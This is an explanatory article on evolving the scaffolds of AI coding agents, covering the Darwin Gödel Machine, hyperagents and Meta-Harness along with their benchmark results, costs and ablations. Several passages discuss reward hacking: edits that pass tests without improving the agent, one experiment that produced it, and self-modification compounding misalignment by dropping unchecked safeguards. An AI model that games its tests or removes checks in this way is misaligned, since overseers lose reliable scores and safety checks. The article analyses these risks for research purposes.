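# Evolving AI agent scaffolds: capability gains with less human feedback, and the risks

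## What an agent scaffold is and what it means to evolve one

An AI agent is a language model plus the code and text that let it act. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To repair a bug in a software project, it also needs a way to open files, run commands and see the results, and a program that keeps calling it until the work is finished. Researchers call this code and text the scaffold, though many papers from 2026 call it the harness. Engineers build most scaffolds by hand, but evolutionary methods automate that work. A program produces variants of a scaffold, scores each one on a set of tasks, keeps the useful ones and varies those again. The model stays frozen throughout, meaning its weights (the numbers set during training) never change.

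### The parts of a coding agent

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) represents an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, which is divided into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The division is easiest to see in an agent that fixes reported bugs.

The prompt holds standing instructions, the bug report and the location of the code. The tools are functions that the model may call, such as one that runs a shell command. Each has a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model writes a call, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output to the model as more text. Memory is the set of rules for what the agent stores and what the model sees again. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the relevant history each time, and the model's context window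 limits how much text fits. The control loop calls the model, reads the reply, runs the requested tool, appends the result and repeats until the model signals that the job is done or the run reaches a limit on steps or time.

Working agents fill these slots very differently. Liu and Han (2026) compared three coding scaffolds in everyday use in *What Does a Harness Buy?* The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model one tool, the command shell, and has no memory management, so an attempt ends when the conversation outgrows the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, put long instructions before every request, and condense the history automatically as it grows. All of this is ordinary text and code, so another program can rewrite it.

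### Changing a tool while the model stays the same

The edit tool is a simple example. Once the model has decided on a change, it uses the tool to put that change into the file. *SWE-Edit* (2026) compares the two usual designs. It finds that find-and-replace, where the model quotes the old text and supplies the new, is efficient for small changes but brittle, because a quotation with one wrong space fails to match. Rewriting the whole file avoids that problem, but it is inefficient, and the model is more likely to make mistakes in long files.

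The developer Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), tried another design in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. His tool tags every line of a file with a short code computed from the line's content, so the model can identify a line to change by its tag instead of reproducing the old text. He planted small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return, in files from React, a JavaScript library. He then described each bug in plain English and had sixteen models repair it, in three runs of 180 tasks each, changing only the edit tool. Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, succeeded on 6.7% of tasks when it had to write its changes in the strict patch notation that OpenAI's Codex agent uses. With tagged lines and the same weights, it succeeded on 68.3%. Bölük thinks the model could often work out the fix but failed to express it in a notation it did not know.

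This is an extreme case, reported by a developer who tested his own invention on mechanical bugs in one codebase. The patch notation did worst for nearly every model, so the jump of 61.6 points reflects the poor starting point as much as the quality of the new tool. For Gemini 3 Flash, which did not have such a poor starting point, he reports a lead of 5 points. The main benefit of a better tool can also be a lower running cost. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), removing an edit tool that works on the structure of the code lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised its running cost by 38.7%, because the agent made extra attempts to repair edits that had gone wrong.

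Memory rules can matter as much as tools. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested one model under two configurations on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The first configuration kept the full history until the context window filled and the run stopped. The second shortened old tool output and stepped in when the model repeated a failing command. With a window of 20,480 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the first configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the results were close.

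Mature scaffolds differ much less from one another. Liu and Han tested seven models in three scaffolds. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs included a control in which they reran the same combination of model and scaffold with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun without a swap. No scaffold led consistently across the models, though some pairings showed clear effects in opposite directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its rivals with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger, easier task set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

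One explanation for these results is that scaffold changes help mostly where the existing scaffold hinders the model. If so, a change that helps one model may do nothing for another. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study, documents that builders of coding agents already tailor scaffolds to particular models. Aider chooses its edit format according to the model. OpenCode gives GPT-family models a patch tool instead of string-replacement tools, even though Grok Code Fast 1 did badly with the same patch format. An automatic search can therefore find useful changes, but they may help only one model.

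### Evolution when the candidate is a program

Evolutionary search repeatedly varies a set of candidates, scores them, and selects some to pass on their features to new candidates. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly borrows this scheme from biology, replacing mutations with code edits and the environment with a benchmark. Each candidate here is a complete scaffold, stored as a folder of code and prompts.

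Variation is an edit to that folder. A language model with its own tools, called a meta-agent in the literature, receives a scaffold and writes a changed version, which might add a new tool or a rule that makes the agent run the tests before it finishes. The meta-agent may be a separate program or the same agent whose code is being changed. Older forms of program evolution altered code at random, and most random changes break a program. A language model has been trained on enough code that its edits are usually at least plausible.

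Scoring belongs to the evaluator, most often a benchmark with automatic tests. The evaluator runs the new scaffold on $n$ tasks and records $r_i = 1$ for each task whose tests pass and $r_i = 0$ for each failure. The score is the average,

$$\hat{s}(\Sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

The hat marks an estimate. Language models sample their output, so the same scaffold's score varies somewhat from run to run, as Liu and Han's reruns show. A search that accepts every small rise in score will keep some edits that raised it only by chance.

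Selection determines which scaffolds the search modifies next. The simplest rule always picks the highest-scoring scaffold. Many designs also give weaker candidates some chance, because an edit with no immediate benefit may enable a later one with a large benefit. These designs store earlier agents in an archive and draw new parents from it.

Inheritance is more literal here than in biology. The child starts as a full copy of its parent's code, plus one edit, so useful changes accumulate along a lineage, the chain of ancestors and edits behind each agent. Everything else in the folder comes along too. If an edit improves the score and also, say, drops a check that the benchmark never exercises, every descendant starts without that check. Model weights play no part in the inheritance, since all the candidates use the same frozen model. Ren and colleagues express the whole step as

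$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}_{\Sigma}\big(\Sigma_{1:t},\, \mathcal{E}\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t ,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is what the agent produced by running on its tasks (logs, critiques, proposed edits) and $\mathcal{U}_{\Sigma}$ is the rule that turns this material and the earlier scaffolds into a new one.

The $\mathcal{E}$ in that formula is the main difference from Darwinian evolution. Biological mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, and only selection separates the good from the bad, whereas the meta-agent has usually read the failures before it proposes a change. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) bases its edits on the agent's own recorded failures, while the model, tool set, budget and evaluator stay fixed. It raised scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. The largest absolute gain was on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in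 simulated apps, where GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%. Scores also rose on tasks whose failures the meta-agent had not seen, but those tasks seem to have had some influence on the search too, because the system accepts an edit only if scores don't drop on either group of tasks.

Informed edits make the search far more efficient than blind mutation, which would need enormous numbers of candidates. But a model that reads failed test results to work out what the agent should have done can also work out what the test was checking, and could then write edits that pass the test without improving the agent.

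### Learning from people and learning from programs

The usual way to make a model behave as people want is to change its weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, does so in stages, typically on a model that has already learned to imitate some example answers. People first see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and they do this many thousands of times. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts the network so that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ comes out as

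$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} .$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the reward for $a$ is higher by 2, it predicts that about 88% of raters will choose $a$. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make answers with high grades more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. Some later variants skip the separate reward model and update the weights directly from the comparisons.

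RL on automatic rewards also updates the model's weights, but the reward comes from a program instead of human comparisons. For a coding task, the program can be a test suite that returns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. For a math problem, it can check the model's answer against the known answer. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. People still write the tasks and the tests, but nobody looks at individual answers.

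Scaffold evolution uses the same kind of signal as RL on automatic rewards, but stores the result in the scaffold rather than the model's weights. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, costly and stable, with effects on everything the model does, and scaffold updates as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context. They also point out that scaffold updates fall outside standard reinforcement learning theory, which assumes a fixed set of actions and observations, because a new tool or memory rule changes what the agent can do and what it sees.

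The practical question is whether search over scaffolds can replace some human feedback, and what is lost if it does. The frozen model inside an evolving agent has generally been through RLHF already, so the search still relies on human judgements collected earlier. It can avoid the next round of judgements by using a benchmark to compare agents instead of asking people which works better.

A person comparing two answers can also mark one down for a fault that no one thought to test for, such as a misleading explanation or a reckless command that happened to do no harm, whereas a test suite checks only what it was written to check. Zhang and colleagues worry that if the benchmark used in their own system misses properties people care about, including safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the misalignment from one generation to the next. An agent may even start raising its score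 without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

### From proof to testing

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow once machines could design better machines, but he offered no algorithm. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, in the early 1980s, did rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But as Ren and colleagues recount, citing a 1987 criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, its success depended heavily on human feedback, because its user interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote the survey by Ren and colleagues, proposed in the same 1987 work that evolution could improve the learning procedure itself as well as the solutions it produces. His Gödel machine of 2003 replaced the human judge with a requirement for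 proof. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward, taking all later rewrites into account. Such proofs are not feasible for practical agents. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which should help a coding agent but may confuse it, depending on the task and how the model was trained. Their Darwin Gödel Machine still rewrites itself, but it tests the changes on a benchmark instead of proving that they help. This makes the idea workable but gives up the guarantee, because a benchmark run gives evidence only about the tasks in the benchmark, and any conclusion about other tasks is extrapolation.

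## How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from a single coding agent with two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views, creates or overwrites whole files. The agent's prompt gives the location of a code repository, the problem to solve and instructions for running the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see, but a simple agent is also easier to improve.

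The agent is a repository of Python code, so improving it is a coding task much like the ones in the benchmark. The design depends on this similarity, because an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software should also get better at rewriting its own. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption.

### The loop

The pseudocode for the whole system is short. In slightly condensed form:

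```
archive ← { (g0, evaluate(g0, B)) }
repeat T times:
    for each parent p in SelectParents(archive):
        c ← p.modify(p)
        s ← evaluate(c, B)
        if c.is_valid():
            add (c, s) to archive
```

Here `g0` is the starting agent, `B` is the benchmark and `T` is the number of iterations. The line `p.modify(p)` is self-referential because the parent edits a copy of its own code. The child `c` then receives a score `s`. It enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents never leave the archive, so any of them can become a parent much later in the run.

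### Choosing a parent

The DGM favours high scorers but gives weaker agents a chance too. It assigns each agent $i$ a weight with two factors. If $\alpha_i$ is the agent's score as a fraction and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can edit code, then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing agent $i$. The first factor rises with the score and the second falls with each working child. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$, which controls how steeply the first factor rises, and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the score at which it reaches one half. The rule leaves out agents with a perfect score.

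Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children. Its exponent is zero, so its first factor is 0.5. Its second factor is 1/5, which gives a weight of 0.100. Another agent solves 30% and has no children. Its first factor is $1/(1 + e^{2}) \approx 0.119$ and its second is 1, so its weight is 0.119. If the archive held only these two, the search would pick the weaker agent 54% of the time. If the stronger agent had three children instead of four, its weight would be 0.125 and it would be slightly more likely to be picked.

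Scores in the SWE-bench run ranged from 20% to 50%, and within that range ten more percentage points roughly double an agent's weight. An agent's first working child halves its weight. The weight never reaches zero, even for an agent that solves nothing. Broken children don't count towards $n_i$, so bad luck doesn't reduce a good parent's weight, but the search can also keep returning to a parent whose edits always fail.

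The system draws two parents at a time for SWE-bench and four for Polyglot, the other benchmark in the paper, so that several edits can run in parallel. It can draw the same parent more than once.

### From a failed task to an edit

In the implementation, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's evaluation logs, although the paper's overview describes the parent as doing this itself. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available to them. On SWE-bench, o1 receives the agent's source code and the record of a bug that the agent failed to fix, including the bug report, the agent's log, its patch, the benchmark's private tests and their results. The agent never sees those tests while it works on the task.

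From this material, o1 summarises what the agent did, lists possible improvements and picks one. It then suggests how to implement that improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the kind of ticket developers file to request a change to a project. The parent agent receives the suggestion and the issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own code as the repository. For this step it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024. All of this happens inside a sandbox.

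The instructions tell o1 to propose features that would work in any repository and to avoid details specific to one project. But because o1 is given the private tests, a proposal could still put the answers to particular tasks into the agent's code. The authors acknowledge this risk. They inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, although a side experiment with a different score did produce reward hacking.

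The use of o1 also means that the system only partly improves itself. The o1 model and its instructions stay the same throughout the run, so a later agent can get better at carrying out a proposal but does not choose what to propose. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do the diagnosis too.

### Testing the child in stages

Running the benchmark accounts for much of the cost, so the DGM tests an agent on more tasks only if it does well on earlier ones. On SWE-bench, the DGM first gives each child 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If the child passes, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

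Zhang and colleagues estimate that running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $350, or just under $6 per task. At that rate, discovering that a child is broken costs about $58, and testing one on all 200 tasks costs about $1,170. Testing all 80 children from the SWE-bench run on 200 tasks each would have cost roughly $93,000, whereas the entire run cost about $22,000.

Testing agents on fewer tasks makes their scores less precise. The standard error of a score $\alpha$ measured on $n$ independent tasks is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. For an agent whose true score is 40%, that is about 15 points with 10 tasks, 6 points with 60 and 3.5 points with 200. Ten tasks are enough to catch an agent that has lost the ability to edit files, but they give little evidence about which of two working agents is better. Even with 60 tasks, the search will often rank two similar agents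 in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after looking at the noise in preliminary runs.

The tasks also come from only three projects. According to the lists in the appendix, all 10 tasks in the opening stage and 153 of the full 200 come from Django, a framework for building websites. Of the rest, 25 come from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy.

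Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, including Python, C++ and Rust. An agent usually writes a solution from scratch in one file, whereas a SWE-bench task can require changes to several files of an existing project. Testing on Polyglot has only two stages, and an agent must solve over 40% of the 10 tasks in the first to move on to the 50 in the second. Running 60 tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, the model used for these exercises, cost about $5.

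### What the search found

After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, six edits separated the best agent from the starting one:

1. The agent checks that its patch changes some source code and not only test files. If the check fails, it tries again, up to three times in all.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. A find-and-replace command takes the place of overwriting whole files. It works only if the old text occurs exactly once.
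4. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the agent summarises the older messages and continues.
5. The agent produces up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model help pick the best.
6. Each new attempt includes the earlier patches and their test results, and the model now chooses only between patches with equal test scores.

The best Polyglot agent developed in a similar way. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each one and gives the next attempt a report of what failed. Its edit tool gained find-and-replace, line insertion and an undo command.

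Hand-built scaffolds such as Claude Code already have several of these sensible features. The search assembled a similar set without anyone specifying them, although the models' training data presumably included such designs. Making several attempts also costs more per task. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

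Small differences in implementation seem to matter a great deal. Agents 6 and 24 in the archive both had the goal of finer-grained editing. Agent 6 kept the old edit command, added modes for changing single lines or words, and solved 23.3% of its tasks. Agent 24 replaced the command with find-and-replace (the third edit in the list) and solved 40.5%. One possible reason is that the code for agent 6's new modes rejects a change that alters the first or last three lines of a file too much, which can block a legitimate edit near the top, such as a new import. The comparison isn't exact, because the printed code changes show that agent 24 built on a version that could already display a range of lines, while agent 6 started from the original tool.

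Agent 24 had many descendants. In the lineage that led to the best agent, a child scored below its parent at iterations 4 and 56, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, stresses in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that a simpler search might have discarded some of these weaker ancestors.

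### How much the scores rose

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues compared this to OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, the best open-source system whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. Running on the same version of Claude, OpenHands scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The search therefore roughly matched an established hand-built scaffold, but it fell short of the best closed-source systems.

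On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again wrote the edits, but o3-mini attempted the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, well above the score of Aider, an open-source coding agent whose developers had tested it against Polyglot for over a year.

The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, but the evolved agent scored about 7 points lower on the larger one. Such a drop is expected when a search picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, because part of the winner's score comes from luck or a good fit with those particular tasks. The full-benchmark score is therefore the better estimate. Zhang and colleagues report no equivalent check on the whole of SWE-bench Verified. The 50.0% score comes from tasks that the search used to pick its best agents, and the benchmark itself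 has since been criticized.

Zhang and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, but they used models from 2024 and early 2025. They note that newer models can manage current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, so the same experiment might produce smaller gains today. They expect advanced tools, external memory and parallel workflows to remain essential on harder tasks, because a model can't incorporate these into its weights.

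### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues tested what each component contributes by running ablations, versions of the system with one component removed or changed. To remove self-improvement, they had the starting agent write every edit, which changes `p.modify(p)` in the loop to `g0.modify(p)`. To remove the archive, they kept only the latest agent that could still edit code. A third version, which they call greedy, keeps the archive but always branches from the agent with the highest score.

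| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the gain fell to 3 points on SWE-bench and zero on Polyglot. Each new agent then descends from the one before it, so any harmful edit passes to every later agent. The greedy version avoids this problem but can still miss improvements that start from a weaker agent.

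Self-improvement accounts for less of the gain than the archive does. When the starting agent wrote every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, more than half of the full system's gains of 30 and 24. Without self-improvement, progress came early and then tapered off, which fits the idea that better agents write better edits.

The share of children that could still edit code offers more direct evidence on that idea. It was 51.3% (41 of 80) in the full system and 32.5% (26 of 80) when the starting agent wrote every edit. It was also 32.5% without the archive, even though agents in that version do rewrite themselves. So self-editing seems to help only when the search has good agents to choose as editors.

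All these comparisons rest on few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeats only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's lead of 8 to 10 points over the two closest versions on Polyglot is larger than that spread, but those versions might vary more from run to run. All the versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, whereas a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. A cheaper version might have closed some of the gap if it had run for longer.

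### Whether the gains carry over

If the evolved scaffolds contain general improvements, they should also help other models and work on tasks that weren't used in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions by taking the best agent from each run and swapping either the model or the benchmark.

| Search that produced the agent | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
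| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The scaffold from the SWE-bench run also worked well with other models. Its largest gain, 40.5 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the search. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than its predecessor. The starting scaffold was evidently limiting its performance, which helps explain the large gain.

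The Polyglot scaffold helped other models much less. Zhang and colleagues count its results with the two Claude models as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are small enough to be chance. More likely, the scaffold mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not. On the full benchmark, 80 iterations of search raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold would have raised the score slightly more, to 32.0%.

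Transfer between benchmarks was also stronger in one direction. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the 30.7% of the agent evolved there, although its search had never used a Polyglot task. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the DGM found general improvements. Tools for working in a large repository are also useful for short exercises. The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 points for the agent evolved there, so features built for short exercises seem to help less in a large repository. Zhang and colleagues regard some specialisation as desirable, since an automatic search can produce a different agent for each kind of work.

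The researchers also ran a version of the search that used only the Python exercises in Polyglot. On Polyglot's other languages, the best agent from this search performed about as well as one from a search over all the languages, and clearly better than both the starting agent and Aider.

### Running costs and the fixed outer loop

One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs $22,000. Zhang and colleagues defend the cost by pointing to the salaries of the engineers who build leading scaffolds by hand, and they expect it to fall as models improve and computation gets cheaper. The cost of a run depends heavily on the benchmark. Testing all 80 agents on Polyglot, at $5 for 60 tasks, would cost at most about $400, plus the cost of writing the edits.

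The agents can rewrite their own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the search that selects them. People wrote the rules for storing agents in the archive and the formula for choosing parents, and neither changed during the search. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, `coding_agent.py` contains the starting agent and `DGM_outer.py` runs the loop around it. An agent could in principle edit the loop too, since it is ordinary code, but the researchers kept it fixed because they had limited computing power. To judge a change to the search rules, the system would have to run a search under the new rules and evaluate the resulting agents. The researchers estimate that reaching the same improvements this way could take exponentially more computation.

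## How later systems change the search

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosis step that decided what to change and the rule that chose parents stayed fixed while the agents evolved. Later systems have altered both. Some also give the editing agent far more evidence, and one runs the search while the agent is already doing its job.

### Who writes the edit

Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) in 2024. In ADAS, a separate meta-agent looks at the agents found so far and programs new ones. The agents can improve over a run, but the meta-agent doesn't change.

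The DGM's agents edit their own code, but they depend on a diagnosis step that people wrote for coding. Outside coding, getting better at the task no longer makes an agent better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of poetry, where learning to write better poems doesn't make an agent better at modifying its own code.

A hyperagent combines both jobs in one editable program. Its task agent does the work, and its meta-agent rewrites the program, including the meta-agent itself. At each iteration, the search draws a parent from an archive, using a rule like the DGM's. The parent's meta-agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left, and it may change anything in the codebase. The evaluator then scores only the child's task agent, so an improvement in editing shows up later, through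 better descendants.

On the Polyglot coding exercises, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM. Over five runs, their median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Both final scores were 4 points below the DGM's, though the hyperagents also started lower on the full benchmark. Rewriting the editor gave no clear advantage, but the hyperagents had no coding-specific instructions.

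The other two tests are further from programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour, and reinforcement learning then trains the robot on that formula. The search used only the task of walking forward. The final test asked for new reward functions that would get the robot's torso as high as possible. These are the median results on the held-out tasks:

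| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM with its coding instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent, as in ADAS | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

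The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning to format them correctly. Some runs can also succeed even when the median is zero. The confidence interval for the version without an archive reaches 0.56, so at least one of its five runs solved the format problem and scored well above zero.

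The DGM that people had customised by hand is a more informative comparison. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. On this evidence, self-rewriting saved the labour of adapting the instructions to each new kind of work. One visible difference in behaviour was that the hyperagents' reward functions nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those from the customised DGM often taught it only to stand tall.

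Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the evolved meta-agents could also improve agents on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta-agents and gave each one 50 iterations to improve a basic task agent. The original meta-agent's median gain was zero, while hyperagents from the earlier runs had a median gain of 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta-agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so most of the gain came from the meta-agent. The researchers credit features that the hyperagents had added to themselves, such as a log of scores across generations and a store of written notes. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

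The format problem inflates this result too, since the basic grader also started at zero. Starting with a transferred hyperagent produced results sooner, but the advantage seems to fade. When the meta-agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

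In the main experiments, people still set the tasks, the scoring and how parents were chosen. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) also removes the outside editor, but it does so by training one model both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold, so the model is no longer frozen.

### What the editor can see

A good edit depends on an accurate diagnosis of what went wrong, which is hard to make from a score alone. A scaffold may discard information at step 5 and fail at step 40 because that information is missing. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta-Harness* that earlier methods compress feedback in ways that remove the evidence needed to connect the two. The methods they reviewed used between 100 and 30,000 tokens of feedback per step.

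For each scaffold it tries, Meta-Harness stores the code, scores and full execution traces (prompts, tool calls, model outputs and state changes) in ordinary folders. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window, so the editor is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, that searches the folders with command-line tools and chooses which files to open. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. The editor may build on any earlier scaffold or write a new one, with no formula for choosing a parent.

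Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces matter on a classification task in which GPT-OSS-120B receives labelled examples one at a time, updates its memory and then labels new cases. When the search had only code and scores, it produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6% and a best of 41.3%. Adding written summaries of the runs barely changed the median, at 34.9%, and lowered the best to 38.7%. With the full traces, the best scaffold reached 56.7% and the median was 50.0%, higher than the best from either restricted version. GEPA, a method that evolves prompts from reflections on past runs, had a median of 32.6% on the same task.

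Those accuracies come from the data that guided the search. On held-out data, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed alternative. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the model's context as ACE did. Most of the lead in accuracy came from one of the three datasets, in which the model must name the criminal charge that fits a case description. ACE was slightly ahead on a chemistry dataset. Across nine other datasets that the search had never used, the average lead over ACE shrank to 2.9 points.

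The gains in two other domains were smaller. For Olympiad-level mathematics, the search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search, but it beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the scaffold the search produced, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built scaffolds from which the search started. The difference is one or two tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks to choose the winning scaffold. Lee and colleagues defend this reuse as common practice on a small, expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for answers to specific tasks.

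The Terminal-Bench run shows how history helps an editor by letting it compare failures, which it could not do if it saw only one at a time. The editor's first two candidates each combined a structural repair with changes to the prompt, and both lowered the score. The editor then identified the prompt changes as common to both, tested the repairs separately, and eventually moved to a safer change that only added to the scaffold. That change produced the best candidate of the run.

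*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of edit, two of which build such comparisons into the search. The ordinary kind, which the DGM also uses, starts from one agent's failure on one task. A "reaction-norm" edit compares the same agent's behaviour on several tasks to look for a recurring fault. A "cross-lineage" edit compares two agents from different branches on the same task. If only one solved it, the other reads the successful attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. No code passes directly between them. The comparisons need no extra test runs because they use attempts the search has already made.

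A simple model explains why comparison should help. Suppose that a task succeeds only if every scaffold feature it depends on works. A failure then narrows the fault to that task's set of features, $C$. If $M$ is the set of features that really are broken, and the editor picks a suspect from $C$ at random and repairs a broken one with probability $s$, the chance of a successful repair is

$$p = s \cdot \frac{|C \cap M|}{|C|} .$$

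If a task depends on five features and one of them is broken, the chance is $s/5$. If a second failed task shares only two of those features, including the broken one, the candidates drop from five to two and the chance rises to $s/2$. Liu and colleagues prove the general version, but their proof assumes that the comparison is sound. When two failures have unrelated causes, comparing them narrows the search to the wrong features.

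Their headline result is on Polyglot, where an evolved scaffold raised the score of the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9%. The 42.5-point increase comes from the whole system, which also chooses parents in an improved way, so it doesn't measure what the comparisons contributed.

Even a well-informed diagnosis can be wrong, and when there are many edits it is hard to tell which ones helped. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by having the editor predict the effects of each edit before it is tested. Their scaffold keeps seven kinds of component in separate files, including the system prompt, the tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). A debugging agent reads the attempts at each task and writes a report on why they failed or succeeded,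 with the original traces available for checking. The editor then makes its changes and records, for each one, the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. After the next round of tests, the system compares those predictions with the results and reverts the edits that failed. The editor can't write to the test program, the logs or the model settings, so it can't disable the tests or raise the score by giving the model more reasoning time.

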